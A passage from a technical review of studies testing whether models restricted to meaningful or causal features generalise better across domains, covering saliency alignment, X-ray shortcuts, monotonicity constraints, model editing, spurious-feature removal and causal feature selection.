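Grimon and Mills measured whether children fared better, which the Sibyl study could not do. Their trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children. Screening teams could see the risk scores for a randomly chosen group of households but not for the others. Access to the scores reduced a combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment by 0.05 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, though that result on its own narrowly missed statistical significance.

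The teams achieved this without investigating high-scoring children more often. Notes from their meetings suggest that they paid more attention to information the model lacked, such as recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, so professionals who depart from a score may still be making good use of it.

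The teams knew what kinds of information the model used, but they received no explanation of individual scores. The designers and the county had also agreed not to disclose which features the lasso had selected. The trial shows that a score can help professionals even when they don't see how much each feature contributed to it. But no group in the trial saw those contributions, so we can't tell whether a puzzling feature like the missing birth dates would have made the tool less useful.

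## Do models that use the features people choose generalise better?

Zytek and colleagues wrote that models restricted to meaningful features may generalise better, citing a single study. That study compared the parts of photographs that people and neural networks use to recognise objects, but it did not include a model restricted to meaningful features.

### Three networks

*Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2019) took 300 images from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and divided each into 50 segments. Crowd workers saw an image with its label and clicked the segments that helped them identify the object, starting with the most important. The researchers ranked the same segments by their SHAP values for each of three networks.

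| Network | Share of its top five segments that people had also chosen (easy images) | Rank correlation with people's order (easy images) | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 89% | 0.31 | 80% |
| ResNet | 87% | 0.30 | 79% |
| VGG | 43% | 0.01 | 72% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that models close to human understanding also generalise better. But three networks would rank in the same order on accuracy and on agreement with people's choices one time in six by chance. The order is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper they report accuracies of 78.8% for Inception, 82.2% for ResNet and 74.5% for VGG, which puts ResNet first.

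The remaining gap is between VGG and the other two networks, and VGG differs from them in other ways. It has about 144 million adjustable parameters, compared with 56 million for ResNet and 24 million for Inception. The version of ResNet in the study also uses building blocks from Inception, so the two are hardly independent cases. The explanation method may have contributed to the gap too, because SHAP spread importance over nearly all the segments for VGG but concentrated it on fewer for the other networks.

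The accuracy figures come from ImageNet's held-out images, so they don't measure generalisation to a new domain. All three networks could use any part of an image, so the comparison can't show what would happen if a developer restricted them to the parts people choose.

A second experiment in the same study suggests the opposite. Other workers tried to guess the object in an image as its segments appeared one at a time, in the order preferred by either people or one of the networks. Within the first five segments, workers recognised 62 images with ResNet's order, 33 with the human order, 21 with Inception's and 16 with VGG's. Inception's choices had been the closest to people's, but its order was less helpful than the human one.

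ResNet seems to have done well because it ranked an object's surroundings highly. For a picture of women in kimonos, people clicked the kimonos, while ResNet also picked out faces and hands, which helped workers guess what the cloth was. By the end of the task, workers had guessed the fewest images correctly with the human order (217) and the most with VGG's (244).

Zytek and colleagues mention this result in their review of earlier work, but it is weak evidence against their claim because it measures how well people guess from fragments. The workers who chose the segments already knew the label, and nobody had asked them to help someone else guess. They may also rely on context more than they realise.

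### Larger comparisons

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks with people. The human data came from online games in which players marked the parts of an image they thought most useful for recognising the object. For each network, the researchers mapped the pixels that most affected its output. They correlated this map with the human map and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two groups of people. A score of 100% would mean the network agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

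The network DenseNet121 had the highest alignment with people, at 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, ConvNext, labelled 85.8% of images correctly but was only 22% aligned, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Only half of the networks matched the human maps better than the average of all the human maps did. That average mostly highlights the centre of the picture.

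Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), two of whom had worked on the earlier study, updated the comparison with newer networks in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. Alignment rose with accuracy up to a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, which captured about half of the variation in the human maps. It then dropped steeply as more accurate networks began to rely on features such as background textures. A comparison of only three networks could therefore show a rise, a fall or no trend, depending on which three a researcher picked.

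These accuracy figures also come from ImageNet images, so we can't conclude from them that human-like features make models worse. A network that exploits peculiarities of ImageNet will score higher there without recognising objects better elsewhere. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the progress of recent networks may partly reflect such shortcuts. If so, the less accurate but better-aligned networks might do better on photographs from another source, which a test on ImageNet can't determine.

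Networks also differ in design, size and training data. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept these fixed and varied only what the network learned to do. At one extreme it learned only to label images, and at the other only to judge how probable an image is. In all six of their comparisons with people, including one with the human maps, the network that matched people best had learned a mixture of the two.

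One of those six comparisons tested the networks under shift by using distorted photographs, and the mixed networks remained accurate on them. But the mixture may have improved alignment and accuracy separately, so the result doesn't show that one led to the other.

The answer may also depend on the task. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that training networks to match human similarity judgments improves their transfer to new tasks. This training helps them retrieve images but may make them worse at classifying.

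### Training networks to look where people look

Comparing existing networks can't isolate the effect of human-like features, because the networks also differ in other ways. Fel and colleagues therefore trained four networks with an extra penalty for differences between the network's map and the human one. One was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. Its alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by 4%. Two other networks improved similarly, and the fourth became better aligned but hardly more accurate.

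For two of the networks, the researchers used the same training recipe without the human maps and got only the accuracy already published, so the maps probably caused those gains. The decline in alignment among accurate networks therefore isn't inevitable, and human guidance can improve accuracy even on images from the same source.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested a similar idea on chest X-rays, with and without a shift between the training and test data. In one task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections. During training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection, and in the test 90% came from the other. A network that had learned to rely on the collection would therefore make errors in the test. The researchers marked a circle that left out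 the edges of the image, where differences between the collections were visible.

The other task was to detect pneumonia. The shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam, and the researchers again reversed its relationship with disease between training and test. The marked regions were boxes around the signs of disease. For comparison, they trained and tested networks on data in which neither the collection nor the beam direction was related to disease.

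The table shows the average AUROC of ten networks per method, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Training method | Heart, shifted | Heart, no shift | Pneumonia, shifted | Pneumonia, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Scramble all pixels outside the marked region | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Penalise differences in the network's internal activity between the scrambled and the original image | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
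| Train a second network to tell the two images apart, and the first to prevent it | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Penalise sensitivity to pixels outside the region (GradMask) | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| An earlier version of that penalty | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

Ordinary training on the pneumonia data produced networks that did far worse than guessing once the shortcut reversed. Most of the methods helped considerably in that case, and three of the five helped on the heart task. Without a shift, the methods mostly made no difference or made performance worse. One method raised the pneumonia score from 0.20 to 0.68 under shift but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.60 without one.

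This differs from the result on ImageNet, where human maps helped without any shift. The amount of guidance may be one reason. Fel and colleagues used maps for almost 200,000 images, while the pneumonia networks had only 2,696 training images.

The improvement under shift doesn't necessarily mean the networks switched to the evidence the experts marked. Viviano and colleagues measured how much the most influential pixels overlapped the marked region. For the best pneumonia method under shift, the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02 by one measure, although its AUROC more than tripled. For the heart, two methods improved both the overlap and the AUROC, but the method with the highest AUROC did not clearly improve the overlap. In an artificial task, where networks counted crosses and the shortcut was a box in a corner, better overlap did accompany better accuracy.

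The maps may be misleading, as they were in the watermark experiments. The networks may also have learned a shortcut inside the marked region, since the direction of the beam affects the whole picture. Viviano and colleagues used small data sets and unusually large shifts, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from their results.

No method tested under shift did as well as ordinary training on data without the shortcut. The test sets differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a hospital able to collect balanced data would gain more from that than from asking experts to mark images.

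### Constraints on the direction of an effect

For data in tables, developers can keep the same features and control only their signs. When Pazzani and Bay did this with linear regressions, the error fell on five of six data sets. They tested every model on held-out cases from the same source as its training data.

Koklev (2025) ran a larger test in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* with gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees. The models predicted which borrowers would default or which companies would go bankrupt, using five public data sets with between 700 and 829,347 training cases. Koklev trained each model with and without monotonicity constraints, such as a rule that a higher ratio of debt to income can never lower the predicted risk.

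The constraints reduced the AUROC by roughly 0% to 2.9% of its value. A 2.9% reduction would take a model from 0.80 to about 0.777. On large data sets the reduction was typically below 0.2%, and often too small to distinguish from zero. The largest reductions, around 2% to 3%, were on smaller data sets where the constraints covered many features.

Constraints reduced performance most on Koklev's smaller data sets, although scarce data is where they should prevent a model from fitting chance patterns. They did so in the prostate cancer study, where they helped only with 100 or 200 training cases. The number and choice of constraints may explain the difference. One of Koklev's smaller data sets describes companies by 64 features, mostly financial ratios. Such ratios often overlap, so some of the unexpected signs may be real, and each additional constraint could rule one out.

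Koklev's procedure also favoured the constraints. He constrained a feature only when economic reasoning and earlier research supported the direction, and he checked the direction against the training data. He left features with mixed evidence unconstrained. A lender that enforced every direction its staff expected might lose more predictive performance.

Four of the five tests used a random 30% of the same data. For Lending Club, the largest data set, Koklev trained on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018, so the test covered a later period but the same company. The small drop in performance on large data sets suggests that the constraints did little harm there, but it isn't evidence that they made the model generalise better.

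### Editing a model by hand

Experts can also correct a finished model. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool for editing *generalised additive models*. Such a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a user can see, for example, how the predicted risk changes with age and redraw part of that curve without affecting the others.

A physician and several researchers used it on the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues had trained. The model's predicted risk of death fell sharply for patients over 100, to about the level of people 30 years younger. This may have been because of a few unusual patients, or because people who live that long may be unusually resilient. The group raised the predicted risk for these patients to the level of slightly younger ones. The change affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in their sample,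 and the model now wrongly predicted death for two who had survived, which lowered its accuracy by 0.0004. The group also smoothed a sudden jump in risk between ages 86 and 87, and set the effect of asthma to zero.

The sample came from the training data, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy on new patients from the same hospitals. Even a test on such patients could not have shown whether the asthma edit was good. In the invented hospital described earlier, patients with asthma had a 6.5% risk of death. Removing the effect of asthma raises their predicted risk to the average for all patients, 10.7%, which is 4.2 percentage points too high as long as most patients with asthma get intensive care. If the hospital starts giving them ordinary care, their risk becomes 20%. The edited model's prediction is then 9.3 points too low, and the original's is 13.5 points too low. The edited model would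 therefore do worse than the original in a test on the old data, but better in a test after the change in care.

In a second model, which predicted whether a child would need treatment for sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), the physician raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure. Most of the lowest readings were probably errors, so the edit might cause false alarms, but the physician considered these safer than missed cases. An edit made for safety can be right even if it lowers accuracy in every domain.

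Wang and colleagues also watched seven data scientists edit a model of loan repayment. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a slightly lower chance of repaying than those with a little more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway. One wanted the effect of debt to run in a consistent direction and thought other features would capture inexperience, while the other didn't want to penalise people for having no debt. Of the other three, one kept the pattern and one would have consulted finance experts first. A model edited to match people's expectations therefore depends a good deal on who edits it.

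One of the seven said that enforcing monotonicity and removing small bumps had made models at their workplace more accurate after deployment. This is the right kind of evidence for the claim, but it is one person's recollection, without figures.

### Removing a feature that shouldn't matter

The most direct way to restrict a model to meaningful features is to delete the others. Accuracy may then fall for two well-known reasons. The remaining features may be too noisy to predict the target on their own, or removing the unwanted features may damage the useful ones. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found a third reason, which applies even when the remaining features determine the target exactly.

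Their example has one training case, and apartments can illustrate it. Suppose that price depends only on floor area and location, all measured as differences from a typical apartment:

price = 2 × area + 2 × location

The data also include the number of photographs in the advertisement. Photographs don't affect the price, but agents take more of them for large apartments, and perhaps for well-located ones:

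photographs = area + α × location

The only training case has an area of 1, a typical location (0), one extra photograph and a price of 2. Since location doesn't vary, the model can learn nothing about it directly. Many combinations of weights fit this case perfectly, and common training methods tend to choose the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Without the photographs, that is a weight of 2 on area and 0 on location. With them, the model can divide the 2 between area and photographs, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2:

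predicted price = area + photographs = 2 × area + α × location

The model indirectly gives location a weight of α through the photographs. The correct weight is 2, and a model without photographs gives it 0. If α is 1, deleting the photographs raises the error per unit of location from 1 to 2. If α is −1, because agents take fewer photographs in good locations, deleting them reduces the error from 3 to 2.

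Whether deleting the spurious feature helps therefore depends on how that feature behaves in kinds of cases missing from the training data. Khani and Liang prove that knowing how the feature correlates with the target, even in both the training and the test data, is not enough to tell whether deletion will help. Balancing the data so that the feature and the target are unrelated doesn't guarantee that it will. The problem shrinks as the training data cover more kinds of cases.

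They then removed features from three models trained on small samples and tested on data from the same source.

| Target | Feature removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left of two handwritten digits | Identity of the right digit, which was the same in 90% of pairs | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Whether a celebrity in a photograph wears lipstick | Whether the celebrity wears earrings | 83.5% | 82.5% |
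| Whether an online comment is toxic | Words for identities, such as "gay" or "black" | 90.1% | 89.0% |

These averages hide much larger changes within groups. The lipstick model shows them most clearly.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
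| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

The feature helped when earrings and lipstick went together and made errors more likely when they did not. If the four groups were equally common in a new population, and accuracy within each stayed the same, average accuracy would be 73.3% with the feature and 77.6% without it. Deleting the feature lowered accuracy by one point in the original population but would raise it by more than four points in this one.

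Khani and Liang also simulated an extreme shift by giving each model whichever value of the spurious feature was worst for its prediction. The original lipstick model's accuracy fell to 66.7%, while the accuracy of the model without the feature stayed at 82.5%. For toxic comments, the corresponding accuracies were 74.9% and 89.0%.

Part of the loss on the comments may reflect mistaken labels, because some human raters had marked statements such as "username is gay" as toxic. A model that ignores identity words is counted as wrong when it labels such statements non-toxic. But some comments are toxic only because of the group they refer to, and for these the identity words are meaningful evidence. The model was a logistic regression on word frequencies, so its losses are not a good guide to those of a language model. The length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tried on a language model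 is not a good guide either, because it changed what the training rewarded and did not delete an input.

A developer doesn't always have to choose between the two versions. Khani and Liang used the original model to label about 50,000 new photographs, then trained a second model on those labels without the earrings feature. The second model was 83.2% accurate, close to the original's 83.5%, and changing the earrings feature could not affect its predictions. In effect, it had learned from the labelled photographs what the original had learned from the feature about unfamiliar cases. The method helped less with the comments.

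Deleting only some of the spurious features can make a model rely more on those that remain. Khani and Liang gave the lipstick model hair colour as a second spurious feature and then removed it. Ordinary accuracy fell from 83.9% to 83.5%, but accuracy with the worst value for earrings fell further, from 68.5% to 66.7%, because the model now relied more on earrings. Similarly, the knee X-ray networks started using a new cue when researchers blocked an old one.

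## Do models restricted to causal features work better in new populations?

Deleting a predictive feature discards information, so it helps only if the feature would have done enough harm in the new domain. A small example shows how much harm is enough.

Suppose a model has to choose between two equally common labels. One feature is stable and matches the label 75% of the time in every domain. The other is spurious. It matches the label 90% of the time in the training data, but a share p of the time in a new domain. Among cases with the same label, the two features are independent. When they point to different labels, the odds in the training data favour the spurious feature's label by

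(0.90 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.75) = 3 to 1

so the best training model always follows the spurious feature. Its accuracy is 90% in training and p in the new domain, while a model restricted to the stable feature is right 75% of the time everywhere. Restriction helps only if p falls below 75%.

At p = 80%, the full model has lost ten points of accuracy and the restricted model none, but the full model is still more accurate. A model that loses less accuracy in a new domain can therefore still be the less accurate one there. One model can also have the higher average accuracy across domains while the other has the higher worst-case accuracy. If p is 90% in three new hospitals and 50% in a fourth, the full model averages 80% and the restricted model 75%, but the restricted model is 25 points more accurate in the fourth hospital.

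### Why causes might be stable

Developers seldom know p in advance. Many researchers have hoped to find stable features by looking for causes of the target. If those causes produce the target in the same way everywhere, cases with the same values for all the direct causes have the same chance of each outcome in every domain. A model that has learned this relation also has the smallest possible worst-case error over domains in which the features may shift by any amount.

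This guarantee holds only if the data include every direct cause of the outcome and the new domain does not change how those causes affect it. It also covers only the worst case, so even when it holds, another model may do better in most real domains.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the idea on 16 tasks using tabular data in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted each task's features into groups after consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner.

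- *Causal* features almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them.
- *Arguably causal* features include all the causal ones. They also include features that the target may affect in return, and features with a plausible but uncertain effect.
- *Anti-causal* features are consequences of the target.
- The remaining features have no obvious causal link with the target.

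| Task | New domain | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight and obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Voting in a presidential election | The US South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Solving a problem in an online course | Other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 |

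For each task, the researchers trained separate models on the causal features, the arguably causal features and all features. They used 12 or 23 methods, including boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed to handle changes of domain, and tried 50 settings of each, for a total of 42,000 models. They chose the settings by accuracy on held-out cases from the training domains, as a developer without data from the new domain would have to.

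The income task shows how the sorting worked. Models predict whether an employed adult earns more than $56,000 a year, and they are trained on every region except New England.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Causal | Age, sex, race, place of birth |
| Arguably causal, in addition | State, ability to speak English, birth of a child in the past year, citizenship, education, occupation, class of worker, weekly hours, weeks worked in the past year, work in the past week, being laid off |
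| Anti-causal | Privately bought health insurance, Medicaid or similar aid, looking for work |
| Other | Marital status, insurance through an employer, Medicare, relationship to the survey's reference person, year of the survey |

Education is only arguably causal because it leads to better-paid jobs but also costs money. Medicaid is anti-causal because a low income is one way to qualify for it.

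*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) later used the same task. Its tuned neural network was right for 82.9% of people in the training regions and 81.5% in New England. IRM, a method that looks for relations common to all training domains, scored 67.9% and 60.2%. IRM's accuracy did not vary between runs, so it had probably learned to predict a low income for everyone. More people in New England have high incomes, so even a model that ignores every feature can lose almost eight percentage points there.

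### All features did best

On all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new one, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features did at least as well as those with the causal features on every task, within the same margin. The results held when Nastl and Hardt gave both labels equal weight in the accuracy score.

On seven tasks, models using all features also lost significantly less accuracy in the new domain than models using only causal features. The causal models lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, where the model simply predicted that every patient would survive.

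Lack of information seems to explain much of this. On seven tasks, the causal model did little more than predict the more common label. A model with four or five weak features has to rely heavily on how common each label is, which also changes between domains. The comparison is a severe test of causal features because it sets a handful of them against dozens or thousands of others.

But the additional features also helped individually. Nastl and Hardt removed non-causal features one at a time, and in the income task, removing any of the five "other" features significantly reduced accuracy in New England. One of these was the person's relationship to the survey's reference person, which can distinguish a household of several generations from a group of roommates. Someone reading an explanation of the model might see this feature as a meaningless administrative code.

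For sepsis, removing hospital identity reduced accuracy. Hospital identity was a harmful shortcut in the X-ray studies, but here the new domain consisted of patients with a different length of stay, so what the model had learned about each hospital could still apply.

Five tasks also had anti-causal features, which are consequences of the target. On all five, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. Models that used only anti-causal features did no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

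On the eight tasks where they could run, five automatic methods based on causal theory never outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data usually found none. In a preliminary trial with 1,000 cases, one of these algorithms identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that they probably misclassified some features. They repeated the tests with one feature removed from the causal set or added to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets of features on each of 14 tasks. No subset significantly outperformed the full set except in the online course.

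That exception fits the causal view poorly. The subsets that beat the full set all lacked the feature recording which skill a problem tests, such as rounding, which is one of the clearest causes in the study and one any teacher would consider meaningful. The feature may have made predictions worse because the mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the new ones, but Nastl and Hardt call the result an oddity that needs more study.

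### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that Nastl and Hardt's experiment did not meet the conditions of the theory. They examined income, public health coverage and voting, the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models. They used Nastl and Hardt's plots to compare how much each feature's relation to the target changed between domains. This relation changed a lot for several supposedly causal features, including race and place of birth in the income task, and age and difficulties with sight or thinking in the coverage task. It changed little or not at all for many non-causal features.

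They infer that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified those features or lacked data on hidden common causes. A third possibility is that a real causal effect varies from place to place. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved results much more in Tennessee than in California.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case in which causal features win. With a single non-causal feature, their equation is

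y = ax + sbr + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is the non-causal one, and s scales the relation between r and y. In training, s is 1, and a shift occurs when s has a different value in the new domain. If x, r and the noise are independent with a variance of 1, the mean squared errors in a new domain are

all features: 1 + b²(s − 1)²

causal feature only: 1 + b²s²

With b = 1 and no shift, the errors are 1 for the full model and 2 for the causal one. If the relation with r reverses (s = −1), the full model's error rises to 5 and the causal model's stays at 2. The two models are equally accurate at s = ½, whatever b is, so deleting r helps only if its relation with the target falls below half its original strength.

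The equation would be the same if r were a cause whose effect on y changed and x were only a correlate whose relation to y stayed stable. The result depends on which relation is stable, regardless of which feature is causal. This fits the reply's main point, that causal theory does not reduce to a rule for choosing features.

The reply explains the 16 results without contradicting them. It defends the theory, but is little help to a developer who has to choose features before seeing the new domain. Nastl and Hardt drew on a large literature to choose their features, and some were still unstable.

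### Hidden common causes

Reddy and colleagues explain in more detail why non-causal features can help. An unrecorded factor may affect both the features and the target, and be more common in some domains than in others. In the food aid data, for instance, a state's economic policies may affect both household incomes and who receives aid. If so, the relation between the recorded causes and the target changes from state to state, even if every underlying process stays the same. Reddy and colleagues call this *hidden confounding shift*.

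In an invented housing market, an apartment costs €2,000 per square metre plus €100,000 for each unit of local demand. Nobody has recorded demand, and apartments are smaller where it is high.

| Town | Demand (unrecorded) | Cafés per 1,000 residents | Average area | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 80 m² | €160,000 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 60 m² | €220,000 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 40 m² | €280,000 |

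Floor area is a cause of the price. But if each town has the same number of apartments, and areas within each town have a standard deviation of 10 square metres, a model that uses only area lowers its predicted price by about €1,640 for each extra square metre. This is Simpson's paradox again, with towns as the groups. In a new town where demand is 2 and the average area is 60 square metres, the average price is €320,000, but the model predicts €220,000.

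If the model is also given the number of cafés per thousand residents, which has no effect on prices in this example, it learns to add €2,000 per square metre and €100,000 per café per thousand residents. In the new town, it predicts the price of €320,000 exactly if cafés still match demand. Buyers might find the café feature senseless, but it corrects both the prediction and the sign of the floor area coefficient. Removing it to make the model more meaningful would bring back the wrong sign.

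The correction works only as long as the number of cafés follows demand. If the new town had one café per thousand residents instead of two, the model would predict €220,000, which is no better than predicting from area alone. If it had none, the model would predict €120,000, and its error would be twice as large.

Reddy and colleagues ran a similar simulation with four linear regressions. The one with a single causal feature learned the wrong sign. Adding summaries of that feature for each domain, such as its mean, restored the right sign but left considerable error. Adding a feature related to the hidden cause reduced the error further, and including the hidden cause itself gave the lowest error. In the housing example, a model with area and each town's average area would also get the sign right. It would still predict €220,000 for the new town, however, because demand there no longer follows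 apartment size.

Their mathematical argument concerns *concept shift*, I(Y; E | X), which is the information that the domain E still adds about the target Y once the features X are known. They argue that adding a feature related to the hidden cause reduces concept shift, since the feature supplies some of the information the domain would have added. One step of the proof relies on a property that they say "usually" holds, so the result is better read as a tendency than as something that is always true.

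Their measurements on real data are less convincing. A target with two values carries at most one bit of information, so concept shift can't exceed one bit, but their estimates for seven of eight tasks lie between 1.88 and 2.13. These estimates can't be correct as they stand, and they don't show how much hidden confounding the data contain. The support for the explanation comes from its logic and the simulations.

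Nastl and Hardt suggest a compatible explanation. If two populations contain the same groups of people in different proportions, and each group has the same chance of a high income in both, the best predictor for one population is also the best for the other. Adding features divides people into narrower groups, which may bring the populations closer to meeting this condition.

### When an intervention breaks the correlation

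Causal features helped in a simulation by Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*. The models predicted lung cancer, first in new patients from an observational study and then in a clinical trial. One model used smoking, diet and lung volume, and the other left out lung volume. Lung volume is a *collider*, a variable that two others affect, in this case smoking and lung cancer.

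In the observational study, the model version that included lung volume was slightly more accurate. In the trial, patients received financial support and treatment for lung volume, which broke the earlier correlations, and the version without lung volume predicted better.

Simple numbers show why. Let s be smoking, c the severity of the disease and v the loss of lung volume, all measured from their averages:

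c = s + e₁

v = s + c + e₂

where s, e₁ and e₂ are independent with a variance of 1. With both features available, the best prediction of c is 0.5v, and smoking gets a weight of zero although it causes the disease. The mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for a model that uses smoking alone. If a trial then restores everyone's lung volume to the average, v is 0 for every patient. The full model predicts average severity for everyone and its error rises to 2, while the error of the smoking model stays at 1.

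Pichler and Hartig knew the causal structure because they had built it, and they chose a change that removed exactly the correlation the full model relied on. Their result shows that causal selection can work, but it doesn't show how often it will. They also found that choosing the right features is not always enough. In a separate simulation, two features had a correlation of 0.9, but only one affected the target. Random forests attributed part of its effect to the other feature. Elastic net and boosted trees did this less, and a neural network trained without penalties hardly did it at all.

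Together, these studies suggest that models restricted to causal features work better when a non-causal relation weakens sharply or reverses while the causal relation stays much the same. The causal features must also carry enough signal. Machlanski and colleagues point out that a cause measured with a lot of noise may predict worse than a clearly measured correlate. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, models using all features did best except when a strong shift affected only the anti-causal ones.

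Such conditions are most likely when people act on the predictions, for example if a hospital used them to send home pneumonia patients with asthma. Nastl and Hardt name pneumonia as a promising case for causal methods and mention encouraging results with photographs of wild animals. Their 16 tasks mostly compare existing groups of people, which may differ from each other less sharply than a population differs before and after an intervention.

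### A causal model is not a meaningful one

None of this directly tests models restricted to meaningful features. In the diabetes task, Nastl and Hardt's causal features are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, strokes and heart disease are anti-causal, since diabetes makes them more likely. A doctor would find these four conditions meaningful and would expect a diabetes model to use them. Most symptoms are also anti-causal but meaningful. They help with diagnosis because the disease causes them.

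A causal feature can also have a sign that many users would not expect. For the task of predicting deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt count height and weight as causal, citing research in which severely obese patients on medical wards died less often than patients of normal weight. A model that learned this pattern would associate severe obesity with a lower risk of death.

The arguably causal set is a closer substitute for a meaningful one because it includes most of the features people would name if asked what matters. Reddy and colleagues compared the three sets on tasks from the same collection. The table gives average accuracy in the new domains.

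| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO, which minimises the error in the worst group | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx, which evens out errors between training domains | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Three of the five methods did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all of them. These results are averages over five random, untuned settings, so differences of a point or less may mean nothing. Boosted trees, the most accurate method, did marginally better with all the features. Using only the strictly causal features lowered its accuracy by about seven points, while leaving out only those with no plausible effect on the target lowered it by 0.3. Nastl and Hardt likewise found that the loss in a new domain was indistinguishable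 between the arguably causal and full sets on 15 of 16 tasks.

A developer who dropped only the implausible features might therefore lose little accuracy, but these comparisons give no reason to expect a gain. The substitute is also imperfect. It excludes heart disease from the diabetes task and marital status from the income task, though many users would want those features. It barely restricts the sepsis model, where it keeps 39 of 40 features.

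The hospital tasks come closest to using features that a professional selected. An intensive-care practitioner helped Nastl and Hardt choose the most important measurements that staff routinely check. These measurements and five personal details made up the 1,445 arguably causal features, which include hourly values and the time since each measurement. For patients insured by Medicare, the model with all 7,491 features was still at least as accurate as the model with only the arguably causal ones, within the margin of error. However, only one practitioner advised on the choice, and the aim was to find causes, not everything a clinician would consider meaningful.

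A study by Nestor and colleagues, which Nastl and Hardt describe, gives better support for using expert knowledge. Models trained on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the hospital changed its computer system in 2008. Accuracy held up surprisingly well when the researchers first combined the raw entries into clinical concepts defined by experts. Each concept grouped different recordings of the same physical quantity, so the model could keep using the quantity when the new system recorded it differently.
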